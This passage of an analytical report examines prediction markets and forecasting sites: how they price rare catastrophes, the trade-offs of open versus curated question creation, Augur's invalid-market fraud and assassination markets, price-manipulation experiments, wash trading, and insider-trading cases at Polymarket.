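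Polymarket's interest terms give limited assurance to anyone planning to hold a position for five years. According to Polymarket, the company pays 4% a year on selected markets from its own treasury, can change the rate at any time and may cap the total. Interest is based on a position's current value, so a trader who pays $500 for shares that fall to $250 earns interest only on the $250.

Gebele and Matthes point out that rewarding only some markets could draw money out of the others and make their prices worse, though they did not clearly see this happening. A trader can buy both "yes" and "no" in a rewarded market, which guarantees her $1 back, and collect 4% with almost no risk. A neglected risk is unlikely to be on the company's list of rewarded markets.

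Interest can't help with disasters so severe that winnings lose their value. Let v be what a dollar would be worth after the event, compared with a dollar if it had not happened. Leaving aside the wait, a trader who thinks the event has probability p breaks even on a "yes" share at a price of

p × v / (1 − p + p × v)

With a 2% chance and v = 0.25, the result is about 0.5%, a quarter of the true risk. The error caused by waiting is instead an overestimate.

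For human extinction, v is zero, because nobody would be alive to spend the money. "Yes" shares are then worthless. A trader buying "no" cares only about worlds in which people survive, where her share always pays $1. With five years to wait and a 4% return elsewhere, she breaks even at 1 / 1.04⁵, or about $0.82, whether she thinks the risk of extinction is one in a million or one in two. The price of "yes" can therefore sit anywhere between 0% and 18%, and readers can't infer the risk from it. Smaller catastrophes don't cause this problem, and Kalshi could have paid out on COVID-19 deaths, for example.

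Prediction polls avoid both distortions because forecasters put up no money. Long waits are still a problem, though a smaller one, because a forecaster may care little about a score she won't receive until 2040.

### What platforms ask about pandemics and nuclear war

Among the large sites, Metaculus invites one of the broadest ranges of questions about global risks, including questions on health and the distant future. It bans questions about individual deaths but allows questions about deaths in aggregate, such as how many people a pandemic will kill. The difficulty is usually in the wording. Metaculus warns that "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" is too vague because countries now rarely declare war. An author would have to define war by something countable.

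Metaculus also offers an example of early detection. Schwarz learned about COVID-19 from the site in February 2020 and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's story and he later worked for the company. Schwarz also thinks that more than ten years of well-calibrated Metaculus forecasts on global risks, health and technology have had very little effect on institutions.

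Good Judgment's coverage of global risks depends partly on what its clients will pay to know, and clients with a decision to make seldom ask about a 1% risk two decades away. The IARPA questions that made the project well known mostly resolved within a year. That format is better suited to early signs of a war, such as a border clash, than to the chance of a nuclear exchange by 2040.

Smaller teams have taken on the catastrophes themselves. In October 2024 seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances that various disasters would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. Members found some of the questions much more interesting than others. Where one member had built a good model, the group reported that model's probability. On risks that called for more judgement, it combined everyone's answers by taking the geometric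 mean of their odds. If one person says 1% and another 4%, the odds are 1/99 and 4/96, and the combined odds are

√(1/99 × 4/96) ≈ 0.0205

As a probability, that is 0.0205 / 1.0205, or about 2.0%, compared with 2.5% from a simple average. The method treats the difference between 1% and 4% as a factor of four rather than as three percentage points, which makes more sense for rare events.

Nuño Sempere, who founded Samotsvety, now runs forecasting at Sentinel, a team that watches for signs of large disasters. The team's software goes through millions of news items a week, and language models pick out the important ones. Sentinel says its forecasters then put probabilities on some of them. A comment on Sempere and Sur's *Sentinel Funding Memo* (2024) said that Good Judgment, the Swift Centre and the professional forecasters at Metaculus were also good, but that Sentinel had the advantage of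 focus.

The team's questions are quite unlike those on an exchange. In the 20 April 2026 issue of *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, Sempere (2026) gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year, and a 1.6% chance of one that would cut the S&P 500 share index by at least 27% within ten trading days. The team's forecasts of an American civil war by 2030 ranged from 0.45% to 3.5%, assuming that a planned change to presidential elections did not go through. Publishing the range is an advantage over a single market price because it shows how much the forecasters disagree about small probabilities.

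Even Sentinel's team has to choose what to forecast. The same issue covered Sudan's war in one sentence, with no forecast, but included several forecasts each about the United States and Iran. Because Sentinel starts from the news, it can also miss what journalists neglect.

Concern for their reputation gives commercial exchanges another reason to avoid the worst risks. In March 2026 Polymarket opened a market on when a nuclear weapon would next be detonated, with deadlines through the end of the year. It drew at least $650,000 in trading, according to The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026). Polymarket advertised on X a 22% chance of a detonation in 2026, then deleted the post and removed the market after complaints that traders could profit from inside knowledge of war.

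The 22% was probably a poor estimate. With ten months to go and money earning 4%, the delay before payout could account for only about three of the 22 points. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reported that the market had been up for only a few hours. The market's title also did not distinguish a test from an attack. Polymarket archived the market instead of closing it, which removed the public record of the price, although many old and settled bets remain on the site.

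Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, had said a few days earlier that regulated prediction markets were not allowed to offer markets on war. Kalshi had listed a market on whether Khamenei would lose power, but when he died it used a clause on deaths to settle at the last traded price. The exchange could offer this market only by excluding death, one of the obvious ways he could lose power.

On Manifold, a user could have asked about a nuclear detonation without anyone's approval, and moderators delete markets only in severe cases. A public backlash is therefore less likely to lead to the removal of the question and its history, which gives the open site a clear advantage in this case.

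### Anyone can ask, but who answers?

The best argument for open creation is that exchanges neglect the questions people argue about most. In January 2026 Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten listed some, such as whether Donald Trump would turn America into a dictatorship, whether building more homes would lower rents, and whether removing Venezuela's president would weaken international law. He noted that some were about the distant future, some depended on another event, and some were hard to settle. When he asked Polymarket why it didn't let users write their own markets, the company cited regulation, more pressing work and a fear that badly worded questions would make it look bad.

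A site where authors resolve their own questions can accept some of these subjects. Alexander linked to a market, then at 65%, on whether its author would feel that Venezuelans were "better off" at the end of the year. Metaculus would probably reject that question, and no regulated exchange would list it. How much such a price means depends on how well traders know the author's politics.

Listing a question about a rare disaster is easier than getting an accurate forecast for it. The dozen or so traders in a typical Manifold market have little reason to be precise about such risks. Suppose a market with the 100-mana pool described earlier stands at 2%, and a trader knows that the true chance is 1%. To move the price to 1%, she must spend about 295 mana on "no" shares. If the disaster does not happen, she gets back about 299, a profit of 4 mana. Given the 1% chance of losing everything, her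 expected profit is about 1 mana, perhaps years from now. The price can reflect the difference between a 1% risk and a 2% risk only if someone makes trades like this.

A bigger subsidy doesn't help much. With ten times as much in the pool, a trader would have to spend ten times as much to earn ten times the profit, so her return would still be about 1.4%. Manifold's loans reduce the cost of waiting, but a neglected question often has too few traders to qualify. The default opening price of 50% makes matters worse, because traders would need to put about 895 mana into the original pool to bring a new market down to 1%. That is most of the 1,000 mana a new user receives.

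Polls, like markets, give people little reward for thinking carefully about small probabilities. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 2% when the true probability is 1% scores only 0.0001 worse on average than one who says 1%. A crowd's answer therefore depends on whether anybody has another reason to do the work.

Open creation can also divide the few people who care about a risk among several questions on it. Rahman and colleagues list duplicate markets among the usual drawbacks of letting anyone create them. Five markets on bird flu with eight traders each are less useful than one with forty, particularly if slight differences in deadlines and definitions prevent anyone from combining the markets.

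It is unclear how many forecasters are enough, because most research leaves out small markets. Mancino and colleagues studied only the thousand most-traded Polymarket markets. Even among these, attention seemed to improve accuracy. A week before settlement, the price was within 25 points of the outcome in 89% of the most-watched markets and 71% of the others, though some of that gap may come from the kinds of questions in each group. The study does not cover markets with only a few hundred dollars in them, where most neglected risks would fall.

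For these risks, a small group that forecasts as a job is probably a better choice than a large crowd that could answer but mostly doesn't. Seven people who spend an afternoon on the chance of a million deaths have thought about it more than twelve passing traders. Such groups are fragile, though. Sentinel says it is short of forecasters and funding, among other things, and a team that size can't cover every subject users might raise on an open site.

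Adegbenro's 131 events would make a good test of how far openness helps. A researcher could count how many had a market on Manifold before they happened, compared with 52 on the two exchanges, and then repeat the count using only markets with at least 20 traders. If Manifold led on both counts, open creation would have added coverage that people can use. If its lead disappeared on the second count, its users would have asked about more events without learning much more about them. The researcher should also record when each market opened, since a market that opens after an event can't help anyone anticipate it.

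## How do platforms deal with spam, bad wording and dishonest creators?

A site that lets anyone create questions will get trivial and duplicate questions, questions that nobody can settle, questions that could reward a crime, and authors who declare false results. These problems need different defences, and a defence against one can make another worse. Curated sites avoid most of the trivial questions, but their users have also lost money because of bad wording.

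### Trivial questions and duplicates

A pointless question does harm mainly by taking up space in listings and drawing traders away from other questions. Manifold therefore leaves most such questions online and uses its ranking and unlisting rules to limit how many people see them.

Ranking works only if creators can't cheaply fake whatever it measures. Early Augur interfaces let visitors sort markets by trading volume. According to a 2019 analysis of Augur's weaknesses by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, anyone could inflate that volume by trading between two of their own accounts for a few transaction fees. Augur later added a different ranking, described in Newswire's *Crypto-Based Trading App Augur Releases New Version*. It simulates buying and then selling shares, and favours markets where the trader would get most of their money back. Faking this is riskier because the creator has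 to leave real offers open to strangers.

Manifold's personal questions are also a nuisance to researchers who test how well AI models forecast, since they often build their tests from questions on these sites. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example "Will I go to the gym today?", which no amount of news reading would help a model to answer. They also break down the questions in ForecastBench, a test that compares AI models with human forecasters:

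| Source | Questions | Science and technology | Sport | Outside every listed subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | 372 | 18% | 17% | 41% |
| Metaculus | 722 | 24% | 2% | 17% |
| Polymarket | 914 | 2% | 51% | 0.2% |

Some of Manifold's 41% may be personal questions, though the heading could cover many other things. Removing every question that contains "I" or "my" would exclude the gym example. Requiring a minimum number of traders would exclude more personal questions, but the typical Manifold market about outside events has only 12 traders, so a high threshold would also remove ordinary questions on little-known subjects.

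Filtering questions can also give away their answers. Some researchers kept only questions that had already resolved, including ones with distant deadlines such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?". That question can have resolved by 2024 only if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set and 10% in another could be answered this way, without forecasting. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been checked by the test date.

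### Augur's invalid-market fraud

Augur's software accepted any question, so its designers relied on financial incentives to discourage bad ones. The token holders who judged results could declare a market invalid if its wording was ambiguous or nobody knew the answer by its end time. In the first version, launched in 2018, an invalid market paid the same on every outcome. Peterson and colleagues give the payout per share as C/N, where C is the total cost of buying one share in each outcome and N is the number of outcomes. A yes-or-no market therefore paid 0.50 a share, whatever traders had paid.

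A dishonest author could profit from an invalid ruling. Suppose she opens a market on whether the score on coding test T will reach 90% by the end of 30 June, but sets the end time at 6 p.m. that day. The score is already 89% and rising, so traders who read only the title buy "yes" at 0.90, and she buys "no" at 0.10. Because the title and the end time conflict, token holders rule the market invalid. All shares then pay 0.50, so she gains 0.40 per share and the traders who bought "yes" lose 0.40 per share.

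In general, an author who sells the favourite at price P gains

P − 1/N

per share. Extra outcomes help her. If she adds a third outcome that nobody believes in, her gain at a price of 0.90 rises from 0.40 to about 0.57.

In the best-known case, a market called "Ethereum price at the end of March 2019?" offered three outcomes: a price below $100, between $100 and $1,000, or above $1,000. The details specified the price at the end of 31 March, Universal Time, but the market ended about six hours earlier. Binance suspected the author of faking trades to push the market up the list, then offering the middle outcome at a price that looked like a bargain but was well above one third. Buyers of that outcome had put up nearly twice as much as the sellers. An invalid ruling would have split the money equally among the three outcomes, so the buyers would have lost about half their money and the sellers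 would have roughly doubled theirs.

Binance was writing before the market settled, when token holders could still have overlooked the six hours. They had overlooked a similar technicality in a 2018 market on which party would control the US House of Representatives, which drew more than $2 million in trading. That market ended after the Democrats had won the election but before they took control of the chamber. Some traders sold "Democrats", hoping that a strict reading would favour the Republicans, but the market resolved to "Democrats". This kind of trick fails when token holders judge a market by its intention, but traders can't be sure when they will follow the written terms instead.

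Joey Krug, one of Augur's developers, played down the problem of misleading markets. He estimated in BreakerMag's *Core Developer Says Augur’s Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam* (2019) that about 95% of them had mismatched dates, and blamed one repeat offender, who used the name Poyo-Poyo. But Brave New Coin's *Augur scam highlights ‘code is law’ vulnerability of prediction markets* quotes him as saying that 10% of Augur's markets were invalid, against a target of 1%. Both statements could be true if most invalid markets were honest mistakes.

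### The validity bond and the later fix

Augur's designers expected the deposit that an author forfeits on an invalid market, known as the validity bond, to keep such markets rare. It started at 0.01 ether, and the software was supposed to adjust it every week. If x is the share of recently settled markets that proved invalid, and x is above 1%, the software multiplies the bond by

(100x + 98) / 99

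When 10% of markets are invalid, the bond grows by 9% a week. Krug said in The Next Web's *Cryptocurrency platform Augur can’t fix ‘invalid market’ scam without huge update* (2019) that a faulty calculation had kept the bond too low. But even under the published formula, the bond would have taken eight weeks to double and about a year to reach 1 ether. A fraudster who gains 0.40 ether for every 1 ether the two sides put up would recover a 1-ether bond after 2.5 ether of trading. Binance pointed to a deeper fault, which was that the bond did not depend on the size of the market, so a fraud that attracted thousands of ether cost its author no more than one that attracted none.

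The developers could not patch the software already running on the blockchain. Until they released a new version, they could only add warnings to the interface, such as advice to compare the date in the title with the end time. The second version, covered in The Block's *The new Augur promises to be faster and simpler* (2020), arrived in July 2020, 16 months after the fraud made the news.

Augur v2 made Invalid an outcome that people could trade like any other. In The Block's *Augur v2 introduces new features* (2019), Augur explained that steady offers to buy Invalid above 0.20 would suggest that the market had a more than 20% chance of being invalid, and that cautious users should then stay away. The payout also changed. According to Augur's *Trading FAQ*, each Invalid share pays one DAI if the market is invalid, and shares in every other outcome pay nothing. One passage in the v2 white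 paper still describes the old equal split.

Under the new rule, the author's "no" shares, bought at 0.10, become worthless. To profit, she has to hold Invalid shares, and Krug expected her bids for them to expose the scheme, so that the interface could warn people or hide the market. A trader who misses the warning loses all of her 0.90, whereas under the old rule she would have lost 0.40.

Augur's interface also gained a filter that hides a market unless somebody has left open an offer that would lose money if the market proved invalid. A sharp trader would already have accepted that offer if the market were plainly invalid, so an offer that is still open suggests that the question is sound. The filter also hides sound questions that nobody has traded on yet.

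### Authors who declare the wrong result

Question creators on Manifold have little incentive to cheat. In the earlier example of a 100-mana pool, a trader who spent 50 mana on "yes" got about 83 shares. A creator who made the same trade and then falsely declared "yes" would gain about 33 mana, on a site that gives new users 1,000. This helps explain how Manifold could begin with no penalty for false results, and why staff took over declaring results when it introduced cash markets. Moderators now correct only exceptional cases.

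Even a few false results can spoil forecasts of rare events. If authors declare the wrong answer with probability e, a "yes" share in an event with a true probability of p is worth

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Suppose e, the chance that a question is resolved wrongly, is 2%. A share in an event with a 50% chance is still worth 0.50, but a share in a 1% risk is worth about 0.03, because two-thirds of its payouts would be mistakes. The 2% is an illustration, not a measured error rate for question creators on Manifold. Automated judges can be no more accurate than this. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for a system that used an AI search tool to look up answers. They also show that such errors can give forecasters a better score for avoiding extreme probabilities than for reporting what they believe.

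With real money at stake, Augur needed a stronger check. A token holder who challenges a result has to back another outcome with a stake of

2A − 3S

where A is the total already staked on all outcomes and S is the part already on hers. If a reporter has staked 1 token on a false "yes", a challenger needs 2 tokens on "no". If "no" stands, the reporter loses the token. In Augur's second version, the software destroys a fifth of it and pays the challenger the other 0.8, a return of 40%. If the cheat fights back, the next stake is 3 tokens, then 6, and it goes on doubling.

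A successful challenge worth at least 2.5% of all the tokens splits the currency into one version for each possible result. Holders have up to 60 days to choose a version and can't switch afterwards. Peterson and colleagues expect any version based on a lie to become worthless, since nobody would want to bet there. A split would also stop every other unsettled market from finishing in the meantime, so the designers hoped that the threat of one would be enough to keep people honest. Their argument depends on enough holders taking part, which Binance doubted because exchanges held many of the tokens for customers, who might not be able to vote with them.

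Augur's judges also need a trustworthy source. Peterson and colleagues imagine a market author who names her own website as the source, reports one outcome, and changes the site after each challenge. However the market ends, some honest judges lose money. The only remedy Peterson and colleagues offer is for token holders to publicly identify such markets and agree to call them invalid.

When a question's author disappears, Augur's no-show deposit has an advantage over Manifold's reliance on moderators because it gives an outsider a reason to report the result. Augur's second version also cut the time allowed to the author's chosen reporter from three days to one.

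### Assassination markets

Within two weeks of Augur's launch in July 2018, users had opened markets on the deaths of politicians, entrepreneurs and celebrities. According to CoinDesk's *The First Augur Assassination Markets Have Arrived*, some specified that the person must be killed, "not die of natural causes or accidents", and others took bets on whether a mass shooting or terrorist attack would cause a minimum number of casualties.

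A market on a person's death can work as a bounty. Suppose someone wants a person dead and spends $95,000 on "no" shares at $0.95 each. A killer buys the matching 100,000 "yes" shares for $5,000, commits the murder and collects $100,000. The two never need to meet. In 2018 the sums on Augur were far too small for this, with about $1.5 million in all its markets together. Vice did find dozens of trades in a market on Donald Trump's death, however.

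Augur's developers had just given up their "escape hatch", a function that would have let them shut the whole system down. Micah Zoltu, who had worked on the project, saw this as protection in case a government took control of the foundation behind it. Giving up the function also left nobody able to act against a murder contract.

Ryan Berckmans, co-founder of the listing site that hid the assassination markets, noted that Augur's reporters could still rule them invalid. Under the 2018 payout rule, a "yes" share bought at 0.05 would then have paid 0.50 whether or not the target was alive. If an invalid ruling were certain, it would remove the market's incentive to kill, which matters most, but it would also give almost half of the sponsor's stake to whoever had bought "yes".

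Curated exchanges can refuse such markets, but death can also settle an ordinary question about who holds office. *Trump Jr.-advised prediction markets invite bets on president's demise*, by the newsletter writer Molly White, compares two markets on whether Trump would be out as president by the end of 2025. Under Kalshi's rules, traders would have received the last traded price if he died. Polymarket had no such rule, so his death would have counted as "yes". Kalshi was also inconsistent, with a similar clause in a market on Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, but none in one on the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell.

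In 2026, traders filed a $54 million class action against Kalshi after it applied its clause to the market on Ali Khamenei, according to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*. They had expected $1 a share and accused Kalshi of using the clause to avoid paying.

### Wording failures on curated sites

After the Augur fraud, Brave New Coin argued that a central operator would not let an ambiguous market open, because its income depends on customers' trust. Polymarket has that incentive and its staff choose the markets, but some of its best-known questions have still ended in disputes over wording.

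Rahman and colleagues collected examples from 2024 and 2025 of markets whose outcomes were hard to determine. One market asked whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in matching trousers and a single-breasted jacket with patch pockets on the chest, and the press hedged over whether to call it a suit. Another asked whether Iran's Fordow nuclear site would be destroyed before July. After an American strike, the two governments gave conflicting accounts, and no neutral party could inspect the site.

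A better definition could have prevented the argument about the suit, since everyone could see what Zelensky was wearing. At Fordow, the facts were not available. Rahman and colleagues suggest avoiding such questions or adding an "unverified" outcome. An editor could also name one authority whose statement settles the matter, but this can produce a result that almost everyone thinks is wrong. In 2006 the betting site TradeSports ran a market on whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace by the end of July. North Korea did, and American officials confirmed it, but the contract required confirmation from the Department of Defense, which had not given it, so TradeSports settled the market as though the launch had not happened.

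When UMA holders vote on a disputed Polymarket result, the system takes tokens from those who vote against the majority. This gives each voter a reason to choose the answer she expects others to choose, which will usually be the truth if the evidence is public and clear. In the dispute over the suit, voters had to guess how others would use a word, and in the Fordow dispute they knew no more than the traders did. The Defiant reports that Augur's foundation, which has proposed a new system for settling outcomes, considers such disputes a largely unsolved problem.

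Polymarket can also add a clarifying note while a market is open. The note may settle an argument early, but it can change the terms of bets people have already made, and it puts anyone who misses it at a disadvantage. Rahman and colleagues say operators can reduce that disadvantage by announcing notes in advance, publishing them at the same time of day and cancelling standing orders before each one.

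Curators have one advantage here because a single team sees every dispute and can learn from it. A later Polymarket question on whether Trump and Vladimir Putin would hug included a paragraph defining a hug. On an open site, new authors can repeat mistakes that others made years ago. But learning from past disputes helps less with new subjects, and questions about AI often depend on words whose meaning is still disputed.

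### What the defences cost honest authors

| Defence | What it stops | What gets through | Honest questions it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit, lost if the question is invalid | Careless wording, small frauds | Trivia, duplicates, death markets, large frauds | Distant events, subjects that are hard to define |
| Fee for each question | Spam in bulk | Anything its author wants badly enough | Questions likely to have few traders |
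| Ranking and filters | Spam that crowds out other questions | Anything people reach by a direct link | New questions, obscure subjects |
| Removal after opening | Duplicates and harmful topics, once somebody notices | Harm done before then | Few, if moderators apply clear rules |
| Review before opening | Trivia, harmful topics, most bad wording | Wording that fails only when events take an unexpected turn | Urgent questions, and those that are costly to settle or embarrassing to host |

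Deposits don't deter trivial questions. "Will the sun explode tomorrow?" has a clear answer, so its author gets the deposit back. A fee would deter such questions, but it would also deter serious ones that only a few people will answer.

Deposits cost authors the most on questions about the distant future. An honest author with a 3% chance of making a mistake that invalidates her question would lose an average of $3 on a $100 deposit. If the question takes ten years to settle and she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, tying up the money costs her about another $32 in today's terms. Paying interest on deposits would remove most of that second cost.

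To deter fraud, a deposit also has to exceed what the fraud could earn, which nobody knows when the market opens. Under Augur's old rule, shares in an invalid yes-or-no market paid $0.50 each, so an author who sold 10,000 one-dollar shares at $0.90 in a market bound to be ruled invalid would gain $4,000. An honest author charging a 1% fee would need traders to cash in $400,000 of shares to earn as much. A deposit large enough to stop the fraud would exclude most honest authors, and a stake as large as the one Hyperliquid plans carries that risk. Changing the payout, as Augur did, reduces the profit from fraud directly and costs honest authors nothing.

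Filters treat an obscure question much like a scam because both begin with no honest trades. Once hidden, a question attracts no traders, so it stays hidden. A person could usually tell an obscure question from a scam by reading for a minute or two, so a site with little staff time would do better to use it restoring sound questions that the filter has hidden than approving every question in advance.

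## Does curation protect against price manipulation and insider trading?

Suppose a site lists the question about coding test T, and an AI company wants investors to think that its tools will soon reach 90%. Someone at the company could manipulate the price by buying "yes" shares to raise the displayed probability. The company could also cause the outcome by timing its next leaderboard entry so that the question resolves "yes". An employee who has seen the unpublished results could engage in insider trading by betting on them. A rival could harm the company without trading by opening the question "Will this company admit to cheating on coding test T?", which would spread suspicion even if nobody answered it.

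Reviewers can reject questions about cheating and questions whose outcome one person could decide. But once a sound question is open, review doesn't control who trades on it or what they know.

### Pushing prices on Manifold

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) describe an experiment that tested price manipulation directly on 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold, starting in December 2023. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought "yes" in the first group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought "no" in the second until it fell by five points, and left the third alone. The trades reflected no knowledge of the events, so a market that responds only to information should have reversed the price changes.

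The researchers excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and any that would have cost more than 200 mana to move. At the time, users could convert 100 mana into a $1 donation to charity, so moving each market cost at most about $2. The table shows the gap between the average price of the markets they pushed up and the average price of those they pushed down.

| Time after the trades | Gap in average price | Share of the push undone |
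|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

By the sixtieth day, 46 of the markets had resolved, and pushing a price cannot change a settled result. Among the 771 still open, the gap was 5.9 points.

Prices recovered more in busier markets. After a week, traders had undone 33% of the push in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in the rest. They had undone 47% where the same question also appeared on Metaculus, probably because they could check its forecast, and 23% elsewhere. These differences are only suggestive because each had a 5% to 10% probability of arising by chance. The researchers chose at random which markets to push, but not which markets were busy, so something else about busy markets may explain their greater recovery. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders,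 63% of the push remained after a week.

Earlier research had been more reassuring. A 2004 review by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded that attempted manipulation had little effect on prices beyond a short transition. In one older experiment, random bets on racehorses stopped affecting the odds within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racegoers could easily recognise an unusual price because they already broadly agreed on the horses' chances. They also think their own results understate the danger, because a real manipulator could trade repeatedly in the same market.

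### When manipulators help

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make a market more accurate. As Chen and colleagues summarize the argument, anyone who pushes a price away from the truth attracts informed traders, who correct the price and profit from the manipulator's losses.

Traders have the least to gain from correcting small price distortions. Suppose a Manifold market has a 100-mana pool and a price of 50%, which is the right probability. Pushing the price up to 55% costs about 11 mana. A trader who knows that 50% is right can push it back by buying "no" shares, and she earns about 0.5 mana on average. She would earn about 2 mana if the manipulator had pushed the price to 60%, and about 9 mana at 70%. The reward roughly quadruples when the size of the push doubles.

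The reward for correcting a price grows in proportion to the pool. In a market where the five-point push cost 200 mana, the most that Rasooly and Rozzi allowed, the correction would earn about 10 mana, or ten cents. If the push cost $200,000 under the same pricing rule, the correction would earn about $9,500, which could pay for some research. But she would have to stake about $181,000 until the market settled, and her average return would be 5.3%. If safe investments pay 4% a year, the correction is worthwhile only when the market settles within about 16 months. Questions that take longer to settle therefore get less of this protection, even in large markets.

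She must also recognise the push as noise. Rasooly and Rozzi model this by letting traders revise their beliefs towards the market price p:

revised belief = λ × p + (1 − λ) × original belief

λ measures how much traders defer to the price, from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (they accept it completely). In a simulation with 11 traders who ignored the price, they reversed only about 40% of a five-point push to the price, because cautious traders risked little money on correcting it. When they accepted the price completely, they reversed none of the push. Adding traders made the correction faster and larger.

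Hanson and Oprea's argument therefore depends on a trader who knows better than the market, can tell a manipulator from an expert, and has enough spare money to trade on that knowledge. The expected profit must also justify the effort and the wait. In a market with a dozen traders and a few dollars at stake, probably nobody meets all these conditions. On a neglected risk, there may be no expert among the traders.

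Rasooly and Rozzi expect a manipulated price change of a given size to last longer in a large market, because reversing it costs more and because other traders may assume that anyone spending so much must know something. Nobody has tested this, and causing the price change would also cost far more in a large market.

Manipulators can also try to move prices with false news. Rahman and colleagues list four pieces of fake evidence, including a leaked email and a set of end credits, that circulated while Polymarket traders were betting on whom the Bitcoin documentary would name. None moved prices materially, while most genuine clues did. This is only one market over five days, and the large sums at stake gave traders a strong reason to check each rumour.

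Outsiders often can't tell whether a trader is manipulating a price or betting on a sincere belief. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested before the 2024 American election that manipulation probably explained Polymarket's high price for Donald Trump. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the identity and motive of the trader behind the high price became known.

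### Questions that mislead by being asked

Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people judge a possibility more likely once someone has described it explicitly. Manifold's default price adds to this effect, because a new question about whether a company cheated will usually open at 50%, which a passing reader could mistake for a crowd's estimate. Augur's untraded market on regulatory action against its own foundation could have misled readers in the same way.

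*Price as Focal Point* argues that such numbers can change what people do. Donors, journalists and officials react to a public probability partly because they expect others to, so a price movement in a thin market can influence them even if it contains no information. The paper's main example is a large market, Polymarket's on whether Joe Biden would withdraw from the 2024 election. The price rose from about 19% before his June debate to about 50% the next day, and became part of how politicians judged his chances. The paper doesn't claim that the price caused his withdrawal, and it concedes that evidence of effects on voters is mixed.

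Curation protects most clearly here, because a moderator can reject an accusation worded as a question. But a popular curated site can also spread a misleading number to a much larger audience, as Polymarket did when it advertised its 22% chance of a nuclear detonation.

### Fake trading on Polymarket

In a wash trade, one person or group is on both sides, so the recorded volume rises while nobody's position changes. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2026), Sirolly, Ma and colleagues looked for such trades in Polymarket's full record since November 2022. They scored each wallet (a blockchain account) by how consistently it closed the positions it had opened, then repeatedly averaged each wallet's score with the scores of the wallets it traded with. A legitimate trading program also opens and closes many positions, but it trades with ordinary users, whose low scores lower its own.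 Wash traders trade mostly with one another, so their scores stay high.

The method flagged nearly 25% of total volume and 14% of the 1.26 million wallets. The flagged share of weekly volume peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back to about 20% that October. Over the whole period, it varied by subject, from 45% in sport to 17% in elections and 3% in cryptocurrency. These are estimates, since no record proves that a particular trade was fake. But transfers of money between wallets and shared display names supported the method, and some of the linked groups contained tens of thousands of wallets.

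Polymarket did not check its users' identities and charged no trading fees, so wash trading cost almost nothing. Many users also expected the company to give a new token to active traders, and wash traders probably wanted to collect more of those tokens, not to mislead anyone about an election. Fake volume still misleads people, because Polymarket's home page ranked markets by 24-hour trading volume by default and readers often take high volume as a sign that many people support a price.

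Wallet counts can greatly overstate the number of independent traders, because one person can control many wallets. Mancino and colleagues found that trading in Polymarket's busiest markets was spread as widely as if about 75 wallets had traded equal amounts. In quieter markets, the equivalent figure was 10 to 23.

Polymarket's staff had chosen all of these questions, but their review did not stop the fake trades. Users could trade with themselves cheaply, as on Augur.

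### Insiders at the Pentagon, Google and OpenAI

The best-documented insider case concerns the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, Army soldier Gannon Ken Van Dyke had helped plan the operation since about 8 December. Prosecutors allege that he opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and placed about 13 bets, worth $33,034, on American forces entering Venezuela, Maduro losing power and related events. He allegedly made $409,881. On those figures, he paid about seven cents for each dollar he received, so other traders had thought these events unlikely.

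Van Dyke pleaded not guilty (ABC News, *Special forces soldier who won $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture*, 2026). His trial was due to begin on 7 December 2026 (Cohen, *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*, 2026).

The Venezuela markets had passed Polymarket's review. Their popularity made the alleged scheme worthwhile, because an insider can win only what other people have staked. On Manifold, an insider betting only against a 100-mana pool could win at most 100 mana. More trading makes a price harder to manipulate but increases what an insider can win.

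A second case involved Polymarket's markets on which people would top Google's search rankings for 2025, which a cautious reviewer might have refused. Prosecutors allege that a Google software engineer used the company's unpublished figures to win more than $1.2 million (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). They say he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then placed new bets when the internal data showed the singer D4vd ahead. Google said he had used a tool available to all its employees, so any of them could have looked up the likely answer before the public.

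Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting WIRED, reports that OpenAI dismissed an employee who had used its confidential information to trade on sites such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the employee or give details of the trades. The article also reports 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets around the company's product releases. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) adds that 13 new wallets bet more than $309,000 shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser.

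The dismissal is good evidence that at least one employee traded on the company's secrets. The wallets are weaker evidence, because new accounts that bet correctly just before a launch may belong to employees, outsiders who heard a rumour, or one person using several wallets. No public evidence links them to the dismissed employee.

### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Insiders can make forecasts more accurate. If someone at an AI company knows that a model will be released on Thursday, her bets move the price towards the correct forecast before others have the news. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket and Kalshi had actively courted people with inside information, on the grounds that it added a "signal".

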